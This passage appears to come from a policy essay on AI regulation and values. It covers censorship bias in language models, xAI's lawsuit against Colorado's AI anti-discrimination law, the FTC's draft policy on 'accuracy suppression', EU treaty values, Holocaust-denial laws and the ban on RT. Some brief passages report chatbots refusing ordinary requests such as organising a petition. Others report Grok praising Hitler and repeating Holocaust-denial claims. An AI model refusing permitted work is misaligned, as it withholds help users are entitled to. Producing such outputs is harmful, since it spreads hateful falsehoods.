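Western models learn from this text too. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that looked for Chinese state propaganda in an open dataset used to train language models, and says the effects may extend beyond Chinese-built AI. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. Noels and colleagues cite a finding by Ahmed and Knockel that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but not when asked in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

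Training data might also help explain why American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Or the models may have learned that organising a petition there can be dangerous for the user. Either way, the Interim Measures can't fully explain the pattern, because it also appears, more weakly, in models from companies that don't have to follow them.

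For China, there is more direct evidence than refusal rates that the law affects models' answers. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that teams from the Cyberspace Administration audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that companies such as 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. This evidence and the official test questions make it very likely that the law causes some of the refusals, though it is less clear how many there would be without it.

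There is no comparable evidence for Europe. Most of the models are American and follow their makers' worldwide policies, so a refusal in Paris is weak evidence of European law's effect.

### The missing comparison

To isolate the law's effect, researchers could ask two models the same questions before and after a duty begins, one that the duty covers and one that it doesn't. The second model matters because refusals can change for other reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion-related content suddenly rose to 30 percent in September 2025. Researchers who compared only that model's refusals before and after the rise might have attributed it to any law that took effect in between.

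Researchers could also test one model in two jurisdictions, for example by comparing DeepSeek's own service with a copy of the same model that an American company runs on its own servers. This would reveal filters that DeepSeek adds to its service, but not restrictions it has trained into the model, because the copy would have those too. In Europe, the comparison could miss the law's effect entirely if a company changed its chatbot worldwide to satisfy the Commission, as TikTok did with its content rules.

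No published study appears to have made either comparison cleanly. Pan and Xu come closest for China. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. But the models came from different developers, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. The closest European case is the election filter that Microsoft added to Copilot in 2024, when the Commission, journalists and researchers were all pressing the company.

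ChatGPT's additional duties under the Digital Services Act begin in January 2027, which will give researchers a better opportunity to test this. They could ask it for the best case for admitting fewer immigrants every week from now into spring 2027, from both inside and outside the EU. They would need to start well before the deadline in case OpenAI makes its changes early, and to give the same request to a chatbot without those duties for comparison.

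## Is anti-discrimination law for AI an imposed ideology, as American critics say?

In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law against discrimination by AI, covering decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. It closely resembles the EU AI Act's duty to check high-risk systems for bias. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Trump administration have since challenged the Colorado law in court, arguing that it is an attempt to force a political ideology on AI companies. Much of their argument would also apply to European law. If they are right, laws that protect rights are closer to value mandates in the strong sense than defenders of those laws admit.

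### What the Colorado law required

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 regulated "high-risk" AI systems, those that are a substantial factor in decisions about education, employment, loans, housing, insurance, health care and the like. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age, religion or another protected characteristic (quoted in National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026).

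A lender's model that rejects people because they are Black treats them differently, whereas one that ignores race but rejects everyone from certain postcodes may have a different impact on Black applicants, even if nobody intended it. The word "unlawful" suggests that the law did not prohibit every such difference, only those there was some legal reason to forbid.

The dispute came to centre on an exception to the definition. According to the text published by the Colorado General Assembly (2024), algorithmic discrimination did not include using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an engineering firm could use AI to find more women to invite to apply. Companies could also test their own systems for discrimination.

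Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and disclose how they evaluated and reduced those risks. Companies that used the systems had to complete annual impact assessments. Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

Colorado's own leaders had doubts about the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and Philip Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce it, later called it "really problematic", as xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026.

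### The lawsuit and the replacement law

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a single national AI policy in place of differing state rules. Jacobs reports in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law* that the order criticised Colorado's law by name, on the grounds that it might make AI models give "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. As a result of the order, the Justice Department would challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would explain how its own powers applied to them.

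xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law compelled speech, discriminated by race, was too vague, and regulated business outside Colorado. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its civil rights division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.

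Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. xAI and Weiser had asked for the order together while the legislature tried to fix the law, so the suspension was not a victory for xAI's constitutional arguments.

Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed its 2024 framework and replaced it with a narrower one based mainly on notices. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, was introduced on 1 May, signed on 14 May, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

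xAI's lawsuit continued after Colorado replaced the law it challenged. Under the April order, xAI can amend its complaint and has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the replacement law to ask for an injunction. Weiser agreed not to enforce the 2024 law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended and that Weiser would hold a hearing on the new rules on 26 October. The court had not yet considered whether an anti-discrimination law for AI compels speech.

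### Does a duty about hiring dictate what a chatbot says?

xAI's compelled-speech argument has five steps:

1. Building a model is a form of expression. When xAI selects training data, writes system prompts and adds safeguards, it exercises editorial judgement that reflects its own philosophy and values, as PPC Land summarises the claim.
2. Colorado's law requires developers to prevent some unequal outcomes but exempts others that promote diversity. To comply, a developer has to apply Colorado's view of which are acceptable.
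3. The law applies to Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people use it for things like screening CVs and processing mortgage documents. Complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" the model.
4. The altered Grok would conform to a controversial viewpoint, especially on racial justice.
5. Under the First Amendment, a state may not make private speakers express its preferred message.

The best reply probably comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), although it was responding to the FTC rather than to xAI. The ACLU largely accepts the first step. It compares a developer's decisions about what a chatbot should say to a newspaper's editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects. But it argues that rejecting a job applicant or charging a higher interest rate is conduct rather than speech. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on sorting job advertisements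 by sex and described discrimination in employment as illegal commercial activity. On this view, a hiring or lending decision is still conduct when a company uses a language model to make it.

That reply works well for software built to screen applicants. The ACLU cites the case of a man who sued Workday, which makes such software, after being rejected for more than a hundred jobs. A federal court allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. Grok is a harder case, because the same model screens CVs and discusses politics. According to xAI, the law covers "any content" an AI generates about a consumer if someone uses it as a basis for a consequential decision.

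Suppose a user asks Grok for the best case for admitting fewer immigrants. The law does not apply, because no consequential decision depends on the answer. If a landlord uploads ten rental applications and asks Grok which to reject, the law does apply, and xAI has to take reasonable care that Grok doesn't sort the applicants by race.

Suppose a manager asks Grok whether workers from a certain country are reliable, then rejects an applicant because of the answer. The answer is an opinion, but it has also contributed to a hiring decision. If xAI responded by training Grok to avoid generalisations about immigrants, the user who wanted the political argument might get a blander one. xAI's claim is most plausible when it is about this kind of spillover.

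But the law doesn't require that response. xAI could restrict what employers may use Grok for, or sell them a separate version with its own system prompt and tests. Even a cautious Grok could still argue that Colorado's law is unjust and that companies should ignore racial disparities. The duty of care is a value mandate in the middle sense, because it restricts certain outputs to protect equal treatment. It would become one in the strong sense only if officials treated opinions about race as discriminatory in themselves.

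xAI may have a better argument about the law's disclosure duties. Courts have struck down laws that made social media companies explain their views on contested subjects, and deciding what counts as bias in a model can involve contested views. A requirement to publish the results of specified tests would be easier to defend than a requirement to describe a model's risks of discrimination in general.

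xAI also describes Grok as answering only to evidence and reason, without "political correctness" or "ideological biases". This sits awkwardly with the claim that Grok expresses the company's own values. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) recalls that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, shortly after an update told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Musk has repeatedly had the model adjusted for users who wanted more right-wing answers. An opinionated company has the same free-speech rights as an impartial one, so this doesn't defeat xAI's legal claim. It does make it hard to believe that Colorado was interfering with a neutral machine.

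### The equal-protection argument

The Justice Department bases its main argument on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a model's output is speech. Under that guarantee, a state needs a very strong reason to classify people by race. The department argues that Colorado broke this rule by making companies responsible for unequal impact, which pushed them to take race and sex into account when they adjusted their systems. It also argues that exempting efforts to increase diversity authorised discrimination in one direction. xAI adds that the legislature made no findings to justify either measure.

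The exception is narrower than the second charge implies. Inviting more women to apply for a job doesn't require the firm to reject any men. Colorado also couldn't legalise what federal civil rights law forbids, so a firm that chose women over better-qualified men could still face a federal lawsuit. But a "participant pool" could be the group that gets places on a training programme, and in that case expanding it for some people might mean excluding others. Critics are right that the exception favours one political aim over others.

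The first charge is harder to answer, because fear of liability for unequal results can lead to unequal treatment. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the mostly white firefighters who had done well, since it lacked strong evidence that the exam itself was unlawful.

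Supporters of disparate-impact law answer that companies should remove unjustified criteria for everyone rather than adjust results by race. The criterion determines whether companies can do this and what they lose by doing it.

### A screening model with numbers

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. There are 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. If the employer hired them all, 50 people from A and 40 from B would do the job well.

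The model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, which are more common in group B. It selects 50 people from A, 40 of whom would do well, and 30 from B, 24 of whom would. It makes 158 correct decisions out of 200, counting both the good workers it selects and the unsuitable ones it rejects.

The developer then considers dropping the penalty for gaps. The table shows two possible results. In the first, gaps reveal little about how well people work, and in the second, they are a useful warning sign.

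| Version of the model | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate as a share of A's | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the penalty | 50 | 30 | 60% | 158 |
| Without it, if gaps are misleading | 48 | 40 | 83% | 162 |
| Without it, if gaps are informative | 48 | 40 | 83% | 152 |

A disparate-impact rule starts from the selection rates. Under a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's rate suggests a problem if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. The original model's ratio is 60 percent, but this doesn't make the model illegal. In a typical employment case, the employer can defend the penalty by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's needs with less effect on group B.

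A pure accuracy rule selects whichever version makes the most correct decisions. If gaps are misleading, both rules favour dropping the penalty. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer lawyers' group NCLC, objects on the basis of cases like this that correcting bias need not make a system less accurate. In a real example from the ACLU, a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

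If gaps are informative, the rules can conflict. Under the accuracy rule, the penalty stays. It may also stay under the disparate-impact rule, but someone has to decide whether six extra correct decisions in 200 make it "necessary". An employer who wants to avoid arguing this in court might drop the penalty anyway, and the Trump administration objects to this pressure.

The disparate-impact rule contains a value choice. It requires employers to justify unequal results between certain groups, even if nobody intended them. Someone who thinks fairness only means judging every applicant by the same criteria would reject that requirement.

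The choices built into the accuracy rule are easier to miss. Because it only counts correct decisions, it treats rejecting a good worker as being as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, and it ignores who bears the mistakes. The original model finds 40 of the 50 good workers in A but only 24 of the 40 in B, so a good worker has an 80 percent chance of an interview in A and a 60 percent chance in B. Yet 80 percent of the people it selects from each group would do well, so an employer could sincerely call the model unbiased.

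Somebody also has to define good work. If the training data uses managers' ratings, and those managers underrated people from B, a model can predict the ratings perfectly and still underestimate how well those people work. An accuracy rule would then favor a model that reproduces the managers' prejudice.

### The FTC's accuracy rule

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed something close to a general accuracy rule for AI. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) carries out the instruction in Executive Order 14365. The FTC (2026) said it was responding to companies that may be distorting their systems for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and cited Colorado's law as an example of a state pushing them to do so. Colorado had adopted a replacement for that law about seven weeks earlier.

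The draft applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The FTC's theory, which Steptoe and Arnold & Porter (2026), both law firms, set out in detail, goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. They have thereby promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that the systems aim for the output that best serves what users ask for or expect.
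2. Consumers believe this. The draft cites an AI developer's finding that people accept outputs without further checking more than 90 percent of the time.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal, without telling users, therefore misleads them.
4. The motive doesn't matter. The company may be promoting its own politics, avoiding public criticism or obeying a state law.

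The draft does not cover unintentional errors. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) notes that the draft distinguishes steering from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. The draft's example of steering is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

In the hiring example, a developer that dropped an informative penalty to avoid liability, and so made six fewer correct decisions, would have to disclose this to its customers, but one that dropped a misleading penalty would not. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

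A company may pursue other goals if it tells users clearly that its system puts those goals ahead of what users request and expect. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the notice must be prominent and cannot be buried in the terms of service. The more a goal departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Few companies would want to announce that their system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy, but Steptoe suggests that doing so could let a company obey both the FTC and Colorado.

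The idea is attractive in simple cases. If a company advertises a chatbot as a reliable source of statistics and secretly trains it to report false crime figures, its customers have a legitimate complaint, whichever political side the figures favour. The draft also doesn't ban any opinion, because companies can choose other goals as long as they disclose them. But it is difficult to decide what an undistorted answer would have been.

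### Who decides what is accurate?

The fullest objection comes from a joint comment by three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026). They agree that accuracy is a clear idea for some systems, such as a medical classifier that doctors can check against known diagnoses, and that single facts in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. But they argue that there is no accurate way for a chatbot to behave overall. A model fresh from pre-training is barely usable, and developers can only make it useful by choosing which answers to reward, so there is no truthful original for ideology to corrupt. A critique by the law firm ZwillGen, *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), makes the same point in its title.

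For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether immigrants commit more crime than natives, and the developer might have trained it to mention that arrest figures partly depend on where the police patrol. Two officials could both say that they only want accuracy, yet one might consider this necessary context and the other an attempt to excuse immigrants.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare the FTC's draft to a rule requiring newspapers to either convince an agency that they put accuracy before ideology or print a permanent disclaimer. They also think the FTC has already taken a side. Its examples of distortion include correcting historical injustices and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". An earlier executive order against "woke AI" in government included critical race theory and systemic racism among the ideas it opposed. A future commission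 could use the same power against what chatbots say about vaccines or climate change.

They object to the disclosure rule because it would make a company admit to putting ideology before accuracy, which the company may sincerely deny. They would find it easier to accept a duty to publish system prompts, since these already exist and no one would have to adopt the government's description of them. Publishing the prompts seems a better way to inform users than a warning label, though it wouldn't reveal what developers did in training.

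The comments also question the evidence about what consumers expect. The draft cites no survey showing that people expect chatbots to have no values. It quotes xAI advertising Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic advertising Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which suggests that companies openly promise different things. The ACLU argues that reasonable consumers expect AI systems to obey anti-discrimination law, and cites a British survey in which 91 percent of adults thought AI should treat people fairly. The survey is limited evidence of what consumers expect, because people can think AI should treat them fairly without expecting that it will.

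The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), with eight other organisations, also asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. Comments closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would not have the force of law. The FTC would have to persuade a court that a particular company had deceived its customers, and the courts would decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's. Companies might change their models anyway to avoid an investigation, much as Google's staff felt they had little choice about joining the EU's voluntary disinformation code.

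Both sides cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case in which the Supreme Court wrote that governments have no business deciding the "right balance of private expression." xAI cites it against Colorado, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite it against the FTC. It fits the argument against the FTC better, because the FTC's officials would judge whether a developer had distorted an answer on any subject. Colorado's officials would have judged whether a system caused unlawful discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans.

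American critics describe anti-discrimination rules for AI as ideology, much as the House Judiciary Committee describes the Digital Services Act as censorship. The description is partly fair, since such rules rest on a contested idea of equality. But the critics' alternative rests on a contested idea of accuracy, and it comes closer to regulating political opinion. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best case for fewer immigrants. Colorado's 2024 law would not have applied to the reply. Under the FTC's draft, the developer might have to warn the user if it had trained the chatbot, without disclosing it, to add the other side's case.

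## Does the European Union claim to be neutral?

The EU lists its values openly in its treaties. American critics say that anti-discrimination rules bring an ideology into AI under another name. If the EU never claimed to be neutral, then finding values in its AI law reveals nothing it had hidden, and it is inaccurate to contrast a neutral Europe with an ideological China.

### A union founded on values

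Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026), lists the EU's founding values as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. Its second sentence says that the member states share a society in which pluralism, tolerance and solidarity, among other things, prevail. According to European Law Blog's *One fattened, six starved?* (2022), the Court of Justice treated both sentences as binding in two 2022 judgments.

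Article 3 makes promoting these values one of the EU's aims. The preamble to the Charter of Fundamental Rights refers to Europe's "spiritual and moral heritage" and calls the EU's values "indivisible" and "universal". It also promises to respect the diversity of Europe's cultures and traditions, but it doesn't mention neutrality.

The idea that rights express values owes much to the German Constitutional Court's Lüth judgment of 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The companies behind the new film won an order to stop him under a private-law rule against deliberately and immorally causing damage. Lüth argued that the order violated his freedom of expression, and the Constitutional Court agreed.

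The court had to explain why a constitutional right mattered in a dispute between private parties. It held that the German constitution is not meant to be value-neutral. Its basic rights protect citizens against the state, but they also form an "objective order of values", centred on human dignity, which judges must respect when they interpret any law. The ruling, the most famous European rejection of neutrality, allowed a man to say more than private law alone would have.

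Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a legal scholar who later joined the same court, objected that talk of a value order hides the judges' own choices. A list of values doesn't determine what a judge should do when dignity conflicts with free speech. His objection applies equally to an AI company that has to weigh the two.

German law does require neutrality in one area. In 1965 the Constitutional Court held that the state must be neutral between religions and worldviews because it is the home of all its citizens. The constitution forbids a state church, but it still commits the state to some values, such as human dignity.

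### The case against Hungary

The EU's Court of Justice went furthest in enforcing Article 2 in a case about restrictions on content. In 2021 Hungary passed a law that prohibited or restricted material for minors that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment. *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* (Río Santos, 2026) explains that the law covered advertising, broadcasting, online services and schools, and that it moved the affected television programmes to between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The government presented the law as protecting children, and its title referred to paedophile offenders.

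The European Commission sued Hungary, with the support of the European Parliament and 16 member states. On 21 April 2026, days after an election ousted Prime Minister Viktor Orbán (Lobina and Martínez, 2026), the Court ruled against Hungary on every ground. De Groot (2026) points out in *Hungary’s anti-LGBTI law and EU values* that this was the first time the Court had found a violation of human dignity. It was also the first time the Court had found a member state in breach of Article 2 itself.

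The Court first found that Hungary's law restricted the single market by making it harder for companies from other EU countries to offer films, advertising and online services in Hungary. A country may restrict such services to protect children, but it must respect the Charter, and Hungary's law discriminated by sexual orientation. The Court then found that the law violated privacy, free expression and dignity. Finally, it held that the measures together amounted to a manifest and particularly serious breach of the EU's founding values.

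Part of this reasoning sounds like a demand for neutrality. The Court criticised the law because it "reveals a preference for certain identities and sexual orientations", and repeated that free expression protects ideas that offend, shock or disturb. But the Court derived both points from equality, dignity and pluralism, which Article 2 requires every member state to respect. A state that wants to promote the traditional family as superior therefore has less freedom than one that wants to promote tolerance.

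Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court on the case, was more open about this. She wrote in her opinion that Article 2 expresses the EU's "vision of what a good society is" (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). She contrasted this society with autocracies and with societies that reserve dignity for the majority.

Ćapeta did leave room for disagreement, proposing to find a breach of Article 2 only if a country rejects one of the values altogether. For example, a country might forbid people to use copyrighted works in political messages without the author's permission. It would be giving more weight to property than to free speech, and the EU might later overrule it, but it would not be denying that free speech matters. On her view, countries may debate how to implement equality for gay and transgender people, but not whether these people deserve equal respect.

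Hungary replied that EU law protects its national identity. The Court answered that EU law protects only a view of national identity consistent with Article 2. In SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, says she doesn't think this lets the judges decide which national identities are "right", because national courts still define a country's identity and the Court of Justice decides only whether it excuses a breach of EU law. That distinction might not reassure a Hungarian conservative. The Catholic Herald's *EU says LGBT child-protection law breaches bloc’s values* (2026) predicted that the ruling would deepen a struggle over sovereignty, culture and "the limits of liberal jurisprudence".

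Ćapeta also wrote that equality for this minority will require "a certain alignment of social values" as well as legal change. A critic could reasonably read this as a wish to change what Hungarians believe. But the judgment binds states and EU institutions, not private people. Rossi argues that Article 2 has no direct effect, so nobody could rely on it alone in a case against a company such as OpenAI.

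A chatbot may therefore argue that Hungary's law was right, just as it may argue for fewer immigrants. But a government that required chatbots to describe immigrants as a threat to society might well breach Article 2. The Article could still affect chatbots indirectly, because judges may use it to interpret vague phrases in other laws, such as the AI Act's "negative impact on fundamental rights".

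### Militant democracy

The EU's commitment to democracy raises the question of what to do about people who use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power, gave one answer in two 1937 articles. He argued that fascism was mainly a technique for winning power, and that it worked because democracies extended free speech and free elections to their enemies. He reviewed the laws that several European countries had passed against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, and called for democracy to become "militant", even if this meant temporarily restricting some rights.

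Hans Kelsen, one of the twentieth century's leading legal theorists, had taken the opposite view in 1932. He thought that a democracy that defends itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy.

West Germany's 1949 constitution followed Loewenstein. It lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to destroy the free democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also covers many countries outside the EU, sets a related rule that nobody may use the Convention's rights to destroy the rights of others. Article 54 of the EU's Charter is nearly identical.

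The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, has let states restrict political activity quite severely. In 2003 it accepted Turkey's dissolution of the Welfare Party, which had recently led the government. The judges found that the party planned to introduce Islamic law and had not clearly ruled out force. But in 1995 the court had held, by ten votes to nine, that Germany violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a schoolteacher. She had been dismissed for her activity in a legal communist party, although nobody had accused her of indoctrinating her pupils.

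A militant democracy favours democracy over its alternatives, and defenders of the idea admit this. The danger is that officials start to treat ordinary opponents as enemies of democracy. The EU Internet Forum's handbook, with its categories of "anti-EU" and "anti-elite" content, shows how easily a programme against violent extremism can extend to opinions that no court would ban.

### Holocaust denial

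Germany, France, Austria and several other European countries punish Holocaust denial. A 2008 EU decision requires every member state to criminalise genocide denial, at least when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. These are viewpoint rules, because a speaker may say that the Holocaust happened but not that it didn't.

Courts have justified the rules in different ways. In 1994 the German Constitutional Court treated Holocaust denial as a false statement of fact, which freedom of opinion does not protect. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights relied on Article 17. It found that the French writer Roger Garaudy was trying to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse its victims of lying, rather than doing historical research.

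The German court gave its most candid justification in the Wunsiedel decision of 2009, about a planned march in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy. The case concerned a related law against glorifying Nazi rule. German law normally forbids restrictions that target a particular opinion, and the court admitted that this one did. It allowed the law as an exception because the constitution was written in response to Nazi rule.

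The court also held that the state may not ban Nazi ideas merely because they are repugnant, and that citizens do not have to share the constitution's values. The constitution expresses the hope that they will, but it does not enforce loyalty to them.

Critics think even this exception is a mistake. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a democracy can fairly enforce its laws only against people who had a chance to speak against them. In his view, a state that silences racists weakens its right to impose anti-discrimination laws on them. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with free expression.

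Critics also see a double standard. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland should not have convicted a Turkish politician for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The court treated Holocaust denial differently because it presumes such denial to be antisemitic and antidemocratic in countries that lived through Nazi crimes. That presumption may be historically accurate, but it means the judges protect one kind of genocide denial and not another.

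These laws can affect chatbots. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. A company that trains its chatbot not to make such claims is obeying a ban on one view of history. The ban forbids dissent from a proposition, so it fits the strong sense of a value mandate, though the proposition is narrow and supported by overwhelming evidence. A chatbot may still explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong.

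### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU's governments banned several channels of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state media outlets. The ban covers television, satellite and the internet, and applies to anyone who helps distribute the channels' content. The governments imposed it as a sanction, without a prior decision by a media regulator or court.

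RT France challenged the ban, and the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022. The judges examined the channel's programmes and found that it had justified the invasion while under the control of the Russian leadership. They held that the ban served the legitimate aims of protecting public order and security in the EU from a propaganda campaign and putting pressure on Russia to end the war. They considered it proportionate because it was temporary and RT France could still do research and interviews. They also thought a warning label would not have been enough.

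The legal scholars Ronan Ó Fathaigh and Dirk Voorhoof called the ban "a dangerous Rubicon crossed". They objected that politicians had silenced entire outlets, whereas a court would normally look at particular broadcasts. The ban's temporary nature is also less reassuring now that the EU has repeatedly renewed it and added other Russian outlets.

The ban formally targets speakers rather than opinions. A chatbot may argue that NATO provoked the war, but its provider could breach the ban if the chatbot republished RT's articles. RT's opinions were still part of the reason for the ban. The judges relied on evidence that RT France supported the invasion, and it is hard to imagine the EU banning a Russian state channel that opposed it. The ban therefore works partly as a viewpoint rule, although RT, unlike an ordinary dissenter, was also an instrument of a government at war.

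### Do the rights serve stability?

So far, we have accepted the claim in the EU's treaties and court rulings that European law is about rights and democracy. Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that this is a mistake. They challenge a view they attribute to most scholars, and especially to Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* contrasts a rights-driven EU with a market-driven United States and a state-driven China.

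Mei and Sag argue that European states learned from a long history of wars to balance interests and contain risks. On their account, the EU continues this tradition, and its technology laws mainly slow down disruption and keep institutions stable. They describe rights as instruments for doing this, or as "rhetorical cover". They conclude that other countries shouldn't copy the EU out of respect for its supposed moral authority, but not that American law is better.

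Disinformation is one of their best examples. They recall the "Great Fear" of 1789, when false rumours about aristocrats set off peasant uprisings in France, and the Nazis' use of radio and film. They write that, given this history, the EU puts preventing risks ahead of individual free speech, and they cite the disinformation code, the Digital Services Act's duties and the ban on RT. American law protects even most false statements, so in this field the United States, rather than the EU, has the rights-based system, though the right it protects is narrow.

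This describes systemic risk well, since an Article 34 risk assessment doesn't begin with a violation of a particular person's rights. But if rights were only a cover, we would expect European law to give individuals little they could use. The table shows what the two main acts give them.

| What happens | What the person can do |
| --- | --- |
| A social network removes her post | Get reasons, appeal to the company, go to an independent dispute body, claim compensation for a breach of the Digital Services Act |
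| A bank uses a high-risk AI system in refusing her a loan | Ask the bank to explain the system's role, complain to an authority |
| A platform does too little about disinformation | Complain to an authority, but not make the company adopt a particular measure |
| A chatbot refuses to write her argument for fewer immigrants | No specific right to reasons or an appeal |

The first two rows count against Mei and Sag, especially the remedies for removed posts, which help people keep unpopular opinions online. The last two rows support them, and chatbots fall mostly under those rows. A user has more rights when a platform removes a post than when a chatbot declines to write it.

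Older cases are also evidence against the idea that rights merely serve stability. The Austrian activist Max Schrems complained that American surveillance violated Europeans' privacy, and the Court of Justice struck down the EU's arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. Both judgments disrupted thousands of companies and embarrassed the Commission. A court that cared only about stability would probably have upheld the arrangements.

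Mei and Sag's account of the EU's motives also doesn't explain why the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. They suggest that the EU wants to stop any one state from using AI to dominate the others, but the exempt systems are the ones a European state would most need to do that.

Stability and values are also harder to separate than they assume. *The regulation of the digital transition in the EU* (de Vries, 2025) treats disinformation as a threat to people's dignity and their right to accurate information, and to democracy and the rule of law. For example, a false polling date might keep a voter at home and discredit an election. A law against such falsehoods would protect both her right to vote and the stability of the state, and there may be no fact about which was its real purpose.

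### Or do they serve the market?

*AI Policy for Whom?*, by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, argues from an openly anti-capitalist position that the AI Act and similar policies embed a very different hidden ideology, neoliberalism. This is roughly the belief that free markets should organise society.

In their view, such laws assume a rational, self-sufficient individual who can understand her rights and defend them. The laws treat people who don't fit this model, such as children or the very poor, as exceptions who need special protection, as in the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. They also argue that companies mostly regulate themselves and treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that harms to whole communities get little attention because the law focuses on individual victims.

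This criticism has some merit. The legislators based the AI Act on the EU's power over the single market, and a person who doesn't know that an AI system helped to reject her can't easily ask for an explanation. But Ericson and colleagues are wrong that the Act has no framework for systemic risks. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks to society as a whole. The Act also contains versions of some measures they propose, including a public database of high-risk systems and powers to take products off the market.

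Mei and Sag think the EU restrains the market for the sake of stability, while Ericson and colleagues think it serves the market at the expense of justice. They can both be partly right, since a law that 27 governments and a divided parliament negotiated is unlikely to reflect a single ideology. Much of the difference also comes from their points of comparison, since European law looks restrictive next to American law but modest next to a proposal for democratic control of technology.

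Their disagreement weakens the common inference that a law imposes on speech whatever ideology a critic finds in it. Neither paper identifies a rule that makes a chatbot praise stability or markets. The AI Act does not stop a chatbot from making the best case against capitalism, or the best case that the Act is a capitalist law, if a user asks. Both papers mainly concern the values behind the law, which make it a value mandate only in the weak sense.

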